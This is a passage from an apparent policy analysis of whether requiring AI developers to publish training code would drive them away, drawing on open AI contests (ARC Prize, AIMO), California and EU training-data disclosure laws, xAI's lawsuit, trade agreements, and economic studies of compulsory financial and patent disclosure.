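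In 2026 the organisers went further and paid teams to publish partway through a contest on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in which a program must work out how to play unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first of these $37,500 milestone prizes for work up to 30 June. Tufa Labs won with The Duck, a program in which an open-weight model plays each game by writing and running Python code. The organisers told newcomers that the fastest way to start was to copy a template or a winning entry.

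Rivals then had months to study The Duck and overtake it, but none did, and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December. This is one of the few cases in which a leader had to reveal its methods before the contest ended. Tufa Labs may have held back its newest ideas for the final round. It also attributed its gains to better base models and the ability to read images rather than to special tools, and anyone could download the same models.

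### Bigger prizes and much higher scores

The 2026 contests were far larger. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries across the two Kaggle competitions. Four teams scored above 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the test used in 2025. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won that competition with 91.25 percent and received about $450,000 across the score and paper prizes. Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 percent. All the winning solutions are open source.

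Chen's total was 18 times what MindsAI had turned down, so V was much larger in 2026. No one has reported a better system whose makers kept it secret, so the measured loss from the rule that year was zero. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, three points above Tufa Labs' winning score. The public and final scores came from different games, so this gap does not show that a better entry lost because of the rule.

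Nor did the publication rule leave the contests with only weak systems. The organisers also test closed models, mostly on the semi-private sets, which allows a rough comparison:

| Contest | Best eligible entry | Closed models and systems built on them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | 18% for OpenAI's o1-preview; 53.6% for a system that could call such models |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03%, at $0.20 a puzzle | 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle; 54% for a system built on Gemini 3 Pro, at about $30 |
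| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup |

GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent when OpenAI's own software let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, so the comparison in the last row somewhat favors the contest entry. Still, the contest entries ran on very little hardware. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 program had nine hours on a single chip. In September, an earlier version of Astra scored 62.7 percent at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

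Most of the improvement between 2025 and 2026 probably came from better open-weight models, which is the biggest problem with using these contests to predict the effect of a mandate. The Duck ran on Qwen 3.6, from Alibaba. Frieder compressed a much larger Qwen model, with 176 billion parameters, to fit the contest's chips. The ARC Prize rules allow teams to build on models like these because teams must publish only the code and methods they wrote themselves. Any other code has to be available under an open-source licence, but nobody has to explain how Alibaba trained Qwen.

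The rule therefore covers the last stage of the work. A team publishes its fine-tuning code, its synthetic data or the program that calls the model. The pretraining code and recipe, which cost far more to develop, belong to a company that did not enter the competition. A few entrants trained everything from scratch, so their published code covered the whole pipeline, but their models were tiny. One, whose paper won a prize in 2025, had 7 million parameters and scored about 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

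### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The trading firm XTX Markets funds the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, a series of contests meant to encourage publicly shared models that can solve competition mathematics. It requires teams to publish more than ARC Prize does. According to the AIMO Prize, a team must openly publish its code, methodology, data and model parameters to be eligible.

The prize money was also larger. The first contest, which ran from April to June 2024, had a pool of $1.048 million. The five best teams could share up to $253,952, and the rest was for the first team to solve at least 47 of 50 problems on both the public and the private tests. NuminaMath, from the non-profit Numina and Hugging Face, won by solving 29.

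More than 2,200 teams entered the second contest, and a team from Nvidia won. Nvidia's *Math Test?* describes how seven employees trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on millions of solutions, most of them generated by DeepSeek-R1 and another Qwen model. Their model solved 34 problems on the final test in five hours, using four small chips.

OpenAI's o3-preview, a closed model, solved 43 to 47 of 50 problems from the contest, 9 to 13 more than the best published entry. But o3-preview was a far larger model and did not have to run on Kaggle's hardware, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the publication rule. Contestants could not have matched those conditions even if they had been allowed to keep all their work secret.

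The third contest began in late 2025, with a first prize of about $270,000 and $1.59 million for solving 47 problems, according to a December 2025 post, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*. As the title suggests, the leading entry had already solved 38 of the 50 problems. *AIMO*, a Wizwand page of benchmark results, lists a winning score of 46. If that is right, the winner was one problem short of the larger prize. A team that close had a strong financial reason to accept the rule, since the larger prize was more than 60 times what MindsAI had refused.

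AIMO also has a 2026 contest limited to fully open base models, such as Olmo and Apertus. This closes the loophole that lets entrants build on Qwen while Alibaba keeps its pipeline secret, but it also excludes the models that have done best. If scores are lower, much of the difference will be due to weaker base models rather than any effect of publication on the entrants.

### Why the leading laboratories stayed away

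OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not competed for these prizes with their best models. They would almost certainly have stayed out even without the release rule, so their absence doesn't give opponents of a mandate proof that the most capable developers avoid such rules.

Kaggle runs ARC Prize entries with no internet access, so a company can't enter a model that runs only on its own servers. It would have to upload the weights of its most valuable product, and the model would have to fit on the contest's hardware. In 2025, each entry had four Nvidia L4 chips for 12 hours to solve 240 puzzles. The organisers valued this computing at about $50.

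These companies can also get the publicity without entering. ARC Prize keeps a separate leaderboard for closed models, which pays no prizes and doesn't require developers to publish anything. Chollet and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores in the documents released with their 2025 models. Even Giotto.ai got publicity from the contest without an official result. In October 2025, when it led the contest leaderboard with 23.19 percent, its chief executive discussed its first place in EPFL AI Center's *Conversation with Aldo Podestà, Giotto.ai* (2025).

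The prizes are also small for a leading laboratory. The $700,000 grand prize in 2025 was less than 0.25% of the $300 million recipe in the earlier hypothetical example. AIMO offers $5 million for a model that performs at gold-medal level in an approved competition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and kept those models closed.

Nvidia, the large company that did compete, behaved as the economic models predict for a business that sells something else. It gave its $262,144 AIMO prize to its charitable foundation, so the money can't have been why it entered. It also used data and techniques from the contest to train one of its Nemotron models, and added the improvements to its free software for developers, which runs on Nvidia chips. B was probably larger than C for Nvidia even without a prize.

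### Grants with conditions

A grant can offer much more than a contest, especially if it includes computing time. In 2024, four companies (Lingua Custodia, Multiverse Computing, Textgain and Tilde) won the European Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge, sharing €1 million and 8 million hours on European supercomputers. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed for Olmo 3, each winner's computing time would be worth about $4 million, or 160 times the prize that MindsAI turned down.

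These were capable companies with products to sell, and they accepted a mild openness condition. The Commission expected winners either to release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings. A company could meet the condition by publishing a paper and keep its training code private, so the challenge isn't evidence of how many applicants a stricter rule would have put off.

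The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute's work, which is enough to matter even to a commercial developer. But the institute already published its whole pipeline, so the funding couldn't show whether that much money would persuade a more secretive developer to publish. A better test would be to offer the same sum to any developer that agreed to publish the training code for its best model, and record which ones turned it down.

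## Laws that require developers to disclose how they trained a model

Companies' responses to disclosure laws should be better evidence about a mandate than contests are, because a law can threaten an existing business. But no AI law in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers to publish their training code, and no prominent bill would. The main laws require safety documents or summaries of training data.

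| Law | What the developer must publish | What it may keep from the public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | A high-level summary of its training data | Training code and detailed data records, though the law has no exception for trade secrets | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | A summary of its training data, on an official template | Training code and methods, some of which officials can see in confidence | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
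| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Trade secrets | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Trade secrets | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Some bills would require developers to disclose more about their data. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would let copyright owners sue for at least $1,000 per violation if a developer failed to tell them which of their works it had trained on. The bill would still not require developers to publish their training code.

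### California's training data law

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use in California or substantially modifies one, including by fine-tuning. The developer must post a summary of the training data on its website before releasing the system. The requirement also applies to systems released since the start of 2022. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them, and how and why it processed them. The law does not exempt small companies or open-weight models.

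The topic of data processing comes closest to the training recipe. A strict official might read it as requiring developers to disclose their actual filters and the reasons for them. OpenAI says it uses "a variety of techniques to process our datasets" to improve performance and accuracy. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words, and a rival could have guessed nearly all of its contents. It puts the data at "trillions of tokens", groups the sources into categories such as public data and data from partners, and doesn't name a single dataset.

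Smaller companies have been similarly brief. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets, including some proprietary data that came from distillation. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), many developers had been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic posted and would probably base their own summaries on it.

The law doesn't set its own penalties. Popular AI notes that the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The total could be large, depending on how a court counts violations. Nobody yet knows how much detail the state will require developers to disclose.

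### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It objected that the law takes its property without payment, compels it to speak and is too vague to follow.

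The property claim matters most for training code. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. xAI says its secrets are its choice of datasets and how it uses them.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, separates two versions of this claim. The first is that the law appropriates or destroys xAI's secrets outright. Hattingh knows of no one who has won such a claim over a trade secret, and doubts that xAI will. The second is that the law interferes with the secrets so badly that it amounts to a taking. To decide that, a court would weigh the economic harm, the law's public purpose and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret.

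Both versions share a weakness because AB 2013 requires so little disclosure. As Hattingh points out, a company can say that it filters its data without revealing a clever way of doing so. A training-code mandate would remove that weakness because the code contains the filter, so the developer could show a judge exactly which secret it would lose.

California could still argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, and that a company can decline by staying out. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Monsanto* for data that Monsanto submitted after Congress had said the government might disclose it. But a developer can't retroactively stay out of a market it entered in 2022, so a mandate that covered only future models would be easier to defend than one that also covered existing ones.

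The free-speech claim depends partly on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California says the summaries are factual information about a product, like other consumer disclosures, so the courts should apply a more lenient test. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting California, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

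xAI has some helpful precedents. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes two cases in which the same appeals court blocked California disclosure rules. One required companies to assess risks to children, and the other required social media companies to report on how they moderated content. In both cases the court objected to making companies express opinions on contested subjects. Publishing existing code wouldn't require an opinion, although a company could still argue that publishing so much was unduly burdensome.

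On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He treated the summaries the law requires as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not a likelihood, MLex (2026) reported. He also criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling did not establish that the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker stressed.

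xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its reply brief it argued that competitors could work out which data to gather for themselves from an incomplete list of its sources. At the hearing on 18 November, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and its decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

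xAI has posted a disclosure that, like OpenAI's, names broad groups of sources. In January it had warned that enforcement would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Eleven months after the law took effect, the leading American developers still serve Californians. But nobody has yet had to provide detailed disclosure, so this doesn't refute xAI's argument about its effects.

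### What the EU makes public

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to disclose different information to three audiences. The public gets a summary of the training content. Companies that build on the model get documentation about its abilities and limits. Regulators can request much more technical documents.

That last set covers the model's architecture, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the training optimises, how the developer obtained and selected its data, and how much computing power it used. It describes much of the training recipe, and officials must protect the trade secrets in it. The European Commission can also ask for access to source code if it evaluates a model. The EU has therefore chosen confidential disclosure for most of the material that a training-code mandate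 would make public.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for the public summary. Developers tick a range for the amount of each kind of data, name the large public datasets they used and describe their web crawlers. They also list the top 10 percent of the domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies can instead list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers can say less about data they licensed, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

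Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the template accepts broad ranges where the group had wanted exact figures. For text, for example, the top range is anything over 10 trillion tokens. By the figures in their own reports, Apertus and Qwen 3 would both fall in that range, although Qwen 3 was trained on more than twice as much data.

OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what a leading company discloses in practice, and is more informative than the California version. OpenAI names its crawler and says it generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and hired experienced professionals to create examples of office work. But Common Crawl is the only public dataset it names, and it doesn't say which version it used. Under crawled domains, it lists types of website, such as patent repositories and "region-specific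 portals", but no actual domains. OpenAI ticks "Other" instead of yes or no on whether it has licensed data from copyright owners.

A rival might learn a little from the remark about office work. The summary omits the data mixture, training settings and reward design, so it would not help anyone rebuild the model.

### Compliance before and after fines became possible

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission couldn't enforce it until a year later. That year without enforcement provides a rough experiment. Models already on the market have until August 2027.

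*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no proper training data summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026, seven months after the duty took effect. It found five summaries to assess, mostly from the open-source community. Some large companies had offered a paragraph or two in other documents. Google did this with Gemini 3 Pro, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* used it as an example of a developer ignoring the template.

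The large companies published their summaries just as the power to fine them took effect. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), for an older model, followed a day later. The summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September, a day before the model entered the EU market.

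The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, tracks developers' public summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the summaries were hard to find and mostly vague. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary. AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, including some from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, but none from Moonshot or Alibaba.

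AIAL has graded 64 of the 80. Only 15 got a B or better for transparency, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI never got above a C+.

| Model | What the developer released | Transparency grade |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, first version | Full pipeline, with scripts to rebuild the data | A |
| SmolLM3, from Hugging Face | Weights, training code and data | B+ |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Weights, training code and much of the data | B |
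| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | Closed model | C+ |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Closed model | C+ |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed model | C |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Closed model | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Weights | D+ |

The grades are one research group's judgment. They also reflect a selection effect, since the developers with high grades had mostly decided to be open before the law required anything. DeepSeek's low grade is consistent with the 2025 Transparency Index, where it also disclosed little besides its weights. xAI's Grok 4.5 got a C, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, so although xAI sued over disclosure in California, it hasn't been much less forthcoming in Europe than its rivals.

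AIAL also lists 46 models whose summaries it thinks are missing. The count is preliminary, and a missing summary isn't necessarily a refusal to publish one. Google accounts for 14 of the models, but it publishes some summaries for whole families of models, which may cover some of these. Four more are IBM's Granite models, even though IBM was among the most open companies in the 2025 Transparency Index, so some companies may have just been slow with the paperwork.

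The timing of the summaries fits a simple extension of the earlier condition for staying in a market. A developer can also stay and ignore the rule. If F is the fine and q is the chance of having to pay it, ignoring the rule costs qF on average. The developer publishes if

C − B < V and C − B < qF.

Before August 2026, the chance of a fine, q, was zero, and the leading developers published almost nothing. Now the fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Publishing a vague summary is only a small burden for a developer, so even a modest q is enough to make it worthwhile.

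The fine might not be enough to make developers publish training code. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum fine of $600 million. In the earlier invented example, publishing the pipeline cost the developer $450 million. Ignoring B, the company would publish only if it thought the chance of receiving the maximum fine was above 75 percent. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. That is a stronger threat because it would put V at risk as well.

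Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. If the Commission later rejects summaries like OpenAI's as too vague, the companies' next versions will show how much they are willing to reveal when they have to be more specific.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

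Developers can qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption without publishing training code. They must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and share it. They must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A model can therefore be open source under the Act but only Open Weights AI in the G7's terms.

The licence requirement still excludes some popular models. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and the Commission's guidelines don't allow that kind of restriction. The guidelines also exclude models that developers charge for.

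A developer that qualifies doesn't have to prepare the technical file for regulators or the documentation for companies that build on its model. It must still publish the training summary and have a policy for respecting copyright. An open-weight developer can therefore reveal less about its training methods than a closed one, because it doesn't have to document them for regulators.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", and any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be one. By the rule of thumb used earlier, Olmo 3, Apertus, Qwen 3 32B and DeepSeek-V3 all fall below that threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 50 times above it. The EU therefore offers no reward for openness to the developers whose training code would be most valuable to rivals. If lawmakers made publishing training code a condition of the exemption, the strongest developers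 would lose nothing by ignoring it.

### Safety laws that exempt trade secrets

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. Their main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks, and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. SB 53 also requires a report with each new frontier model. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, although California makes them describe what kind of material they removed and why. Hattingh thinks this exception and the laws' focus on preventing mass deaths make them safer from a challenge like xAI's. The exception also lets a developer comply with both laws while keeping its whole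 training pipeline secret, so the laws are nearly useless for predicting the effect of a training-code mandate.

### Trade agreements that protect source code

Some countries have promised not to demand foreign companies' source code. Under Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada agreement, which took effect in 2020, none of the three governments may require access to source code owned by a person from another member country as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower ban, which covers only mass-market software.

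An exception in the North American clause lets regulators and courts make a company hand over source code for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Canada could probably use this exception to inspect OpenAI's code, but it could not use it to make OpenAI publish the code.

The agreement's general exceptions might permit a publication rule, since they allow measures necessary for purposes such as protecting human life or health. There is also a separate exception for national security. Under the general exceptions, the rule would be hard to defend as "necessary", because the United States could argue that confidential inspection would protect the public just as well and do less damage to the company.

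There is also a decent argument that the clause doesn't apply to training code. It protects the source code of the software on sale and of products containing that software. A customer who buys access to a chatbot uses its weights and inference code, while the training program is separate software that stays with the developer. A lawyer for the developer would reply that the training algorithm produced the product and deserves the same protection. The negotiators wrote the clause before anyone was debating mandates like this one.

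The clause wouldn't stop the United States from imposing a mandate on American companies, because it protects only owners from another member country. The EU isn't a party to the agreement, although it has made similar promises to some of its trading partners, including Britain and Japan. These clauses mainly restrict mid-sized countries such as Canada, which would already find it hard to enforce a publication rule because a developer could leave without losing much revenue.

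In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in World Trade Organization talks, saying it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies.

### The objection that small developers suffer most

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, objects to disclosure laws for a different reason. Perault argues that these laws hurt what the firm calls "Little Tech" more than large companies. A developer faces penalties for mistakes, so it must pay people to check every statement. Google has lawyers to do this, but a startup may not have any, and it may have to comply with a different law in each state.

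This is a sensible point about fixed costs. A disclosure that cost $200,000 to prepare would take 10 percent of annual revenue at a startup with $2 million in revenue, but 0.001 percent at a company with $20 billion. Perault expects the industry to become more concentrated as a result.

Perault would replace most mandates with a short fact sheet listing items such as the model's release date, the languages it supports and its scores on standard tests. The only fact about training data would be its cutoff date. Companies that only fine-tune someone else's model would have lighter duties, since they often don't know how the original developer trained it. This second suggestion is reasonable, because AB 2013 covers fine-tuners, and Mondaq warns that they may find it practically impossible to check the data behind a pretrained model.

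Supporters of disclosure point out that small teams have already done it. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the Apertus team and Hugging Face both produced good EU summaries, and ask why much richer companies can't. Small developers such as Pleias, a French startup, received some of the highest grades on AIAL's list. This is good evidence that the form isn't too long for a small team, but weaker evidence about the typical startup, because these developers had chosen their data with publication in mind. A company that had scraped whatever it could find would have more to check and more to fear from copyright owners.

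Legislators can also exempt small companies, as California and New York did with their $500 million thresholds, or give them a shorter form, as the EU did for crawled websites. Either measure deals with most of Perault's objection to paperwork.

Training code is different because the main harm to a developer from publishing it is that it helps rivals. A startup whose only asset is its training method could lose its business if a richer company copied it, so a revenue threshold would be at least as valuable here. But the mandate would still cover large developers, including those that earn the most from being ahead, so the threshold would not address the fear that the most capable developers would leave.

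### Exit, lawsuits and thin compliance

The best-known case of a developer withholding a model from Europe is Meta's, and it had little to do with having to publish anything. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models, which could interpret images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Axios reported at the time that Meta's problem was training on Europeans' data under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, rather than the AI Act. The licence for Llama 3.2 then gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal models, although Europeans could still use products that contained them.

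Meta's decision came a year before the duty to publish training summaries began. Privacy law seems to have slowed other launches too, according to a study covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). These cases show that developers will keep a model out of a market as large as the EU when they dislike its rules. But such a decision can be temporary or selective. Meta has published an EU training summary for its newer flagship, Muse Spark.

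No leading developer has publicly left California or the EU because it had to publish a training summary, though some may have delayed a model without saying why or never entered those markets. xAI is the only one to have sued over AB 2013, and it kept its product on sale during the lawsuit. Suing is an attractive first move because a developer can keep V while it tries to avoid C. Since xAI sued over a few vague paragraphs, a law that required training code would almost certainly face lawsuits from several developers, with stronger claims.

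Most large developers have disclosed only the minimum that might satisfy the law. Fuller disclosure has come mainly from Apertus, Hugging Face and others that were already open, though the summaries from OpenAI, DeepSeek and ByteDance contain some information that the public would probably not have had otherwise. Under both training-data laws, developers have so far been able to keep C close to zero by writing vaguely. They could not do that with training code if the law defined it as carefully as the G7 did, including all its settings, and regulators checked that the published code was the code used to train the model.

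## What compulsory disclosure did in other fields

AI developers have been able to obey disclosure laws by writing vague summaries. Companies in other industries have faced rules that were harder to evade, and some of those rules applied only to certain firms. Researchers can compare these firms with the exempt ones, which removes much of the selection effect that makes open and closed AI models hard to compare.

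None of these rules covered anything quite like training code. How well a result applies to AI depends on what the firms had to reveal, what they got in return, how easily they could avoid the rule and whether their rivals had to follow it too.

### European companies that had to publish their accounts

EU law requires limited-liability companies to publish their accounts, including those not listed on a stock exchange. A full set includes an income statement and a report on the company's strategy, risks and research. Countries may let smaller private companies publish less, often just a shortened balance sheet. For much of the 2000s and 2010s, the highest size limits the EU allowed for this exemption were around €4 million in assets, €8 million in sales and 50 employees, and some countries set lower ones.

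Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, used these cut-offs to estimate how publication affects innovation. A limit of 50 employees catches more companies in an industry that needs many workers than in one that needs expensive machines. The same national rule therefore covers a large share of some industries and a small share of others. Real differences in company size between countries could distort the comparison, so the researchers took a standard European mix of company sizes for each industry and calculated what share of it each country's cut-offs would catch. They then estimated

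innovation = β × share that must report fully + country effect + industry effect + noise,

with new country and industry effects for each year. The country effect accounts for things like national tax policy, and the industry effect for booms and slumps that hit an industry across Europe. β is the effect of compulsory reporting.

Exempt companies still had to prepare full accounts for themselves and their shareholders, so the study measures the effect of publishing the information rather than the cost of preparing it. This makes it more relevant to spillovers than most research on regulation.

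The innovation data came from a confidential EU survey covering up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. A company counted as innovating if it introduced something new or significantly improved for that company, even if other companies already had it. In the average industry, 38 percent of companies did.

Requiring another 10 percent of an industry's companies to report fully lowered the share that innovated by 1.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent of the average share. The number of companies with innovations new to their market also fell by 6 percent, and the number with innovations new to their country fell by 10 percent. Companies developed fewer innovations themselves, but how often they adopted other people's did not change significantly.

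The average company's spending on innovation also fell, by 16 percent, but the industry's total spending did not. The average gives every company's percentage change equal weight, regardless of how much the company spends. If nine companies that spend €1 million each cut this by 20 percent, and a tenth raises its spending of €91 million by 2 percent, the average change is a fall of about 18 percent, but the total stays at about €100 million. Similarly, Breuer and colleagues found that smaller companies cut back, while total spending rose among those with at least 250 employees.

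Some companies gained from reading other companies' accounts. Reporting by a company's competitors, suppliers and customers had a positive effect, and separating out that effect made the estimated negative effect of the company's own duty to report larger (2.3 points instead of 1.8).

Germany provided a second test. It had barely enforced the rule, and only 5 to 10 percent of limited companies complied. In 2007 it introduced central enforcement and escalating fines. Compliance rose above 90 percent, and the accounts of more than 900,000 companies became public for the first time. The reform didn't affect businesses whose owners have unlimited liability, so Breuer and colleagues compared local industries with many limited companies to those with few.

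Innovation fell more where more companies had to publish their accounts, and total local spending on innovation fell too. The decline was largest in places where an industry had only a few firms, some of which stopped innovating altogether. A small company may earn good profits in a niche that nobody else has noticed, until larger competitors see from its accounts that the niche is worth entering. The financial crisis, which began soon after the reform, probably doesn't explain the result, because companies in the places most affected by the reform became less likely to name a lack of finance as an obstacle to innovation.

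This mechanism applies imperfectly to AI. Rivals already know that there is money in leading AI models, so they would learn little from a disclosure that the market is profitable. Training code would show them how to compete in it, which could cost a developer far more.

The study is also weak evidence of how a leading AI developer would respond to a new disclosure duty. The largest European companies, which are the closest comparison, had to publish full accounts wherever the cut-offs were, so they may have gained only because smaller companies had to start publishing too.

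The study also cannot show whether developers would leave a market. The average company in the survey made only 2 percent of its sales abroad, so it could not realistically leave its home market. Breuer and colleagues cite earlier research showing that some European firms kept their size below the cut-offs, at a cost, to avoid disclosure. An AI developer near a threshold for revenue or computing power could do the same, unless it was trying to build the world's best model.

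### Inventors who had to publish sooner

Patents reveal technical methods, so they are closer to training code than financial accounts are. Before the American Inventors Protection Act, the United States kept a patent application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The Act changed this for applications filed from 29 November 2000 onward, most of which the patent office publishes 18 months after filing, as most other countries already did.

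More than two dozen Nobel laureates opposed the change because they thought it would harm small inventors. Congress added two protections. Applicants could keep their applications secret until grant if they gave up foreign patents, and about 8.6 percent of successful applicants chose secrecy. Patent holders could also claim royalties from anyone who used the invention between publication and grant, if the claims stayed substantially the same.

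Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, examined 316,563 US patents that each had a European "twin", a patent on the same invention. The European Patent Office had always published after 18 months, so the law changed the treatment of only one twin. The estimated effect is

(US after − US before) − (European after − European before).

Anything that made the inventions more or less important should affect both twins and cancel out. The average reduction in secrecy is about two years in the working paper and about a year and a half in the 2023 journal version.

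Later patents cited the US twins 14.7 percent more often in the ten years after publication, which suggests that more inventors learned from them. There was no such increase over the first three years. The law also seems to have steered inventors away from repeating others' work. Nearly identical patents in the same field became less alike, while more distant ones became more alike, as if inventors were borrowing ideas from further away.

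In *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020) measured duplication more directly by counting rejected patent claims. When examiners reject a claim because an earlier patent makes it obvious or not new, they name that patent. The study used three methods, one of which compared patents filed just before the law took effect with those filed just after. Earlier publication reduced duplicated claims in later applications by 2.9 to 14.3 percent.

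Research spending rose as well, according to Hegde and colleagues. Companies in fields with long waits for a patent had the most secrecy to lose. Those whose applications were published about 16 months sooner than they would have been increased their research and development spending by around 4 percent. The researchers compare this to the effect of raising the US tax credit for research from 20 percent to at least 26 percent. But this estimate compares companies rather than twin patents, so it controls for fewer other differences.

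### A study of the same law that found the opposite

Valentine (2019), in *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The study compared companies whose inventions had typically stayed secret for more than 18 months with companies whose inventions had typically become public within that time. Over the five years after the law, the first group's R&D intensity (research spending relative to company size) fell by 10 to 13 percent relative to the second group's. Smaller companies accounted for the fall, while the largest quarter of companies didn't cut back and gained market share.

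The two studies probably disagree partly because they measure different things. Hegde and colleagues compare fields with long and short waits. In a field with long waits, a company's own applications came out sooner, but so did its rivals'. The estimate therefore combines the harm from revealing its own applications sooner with the benefit of reading its rivals' sooner. In Valentine's study, both groups of companies could read everyone else's applications sooner, but only one group had to reveal its own sooner. Comparing those groups comes closer to isolating the harm to the company that discloses.

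The samples differ too. The 4 percent figure comes from listed companies with more than $50 million in annual sales, so it leaves out many of the small companies that Valentine found were hurt most.

How long a company's inventions stay secret depends partly on its choices, such as where it files first, so the two groups Valentine compared may have differed in other ways. Valentine got similar results with matched companies and with European companies as the comparison group, which makes such differences a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

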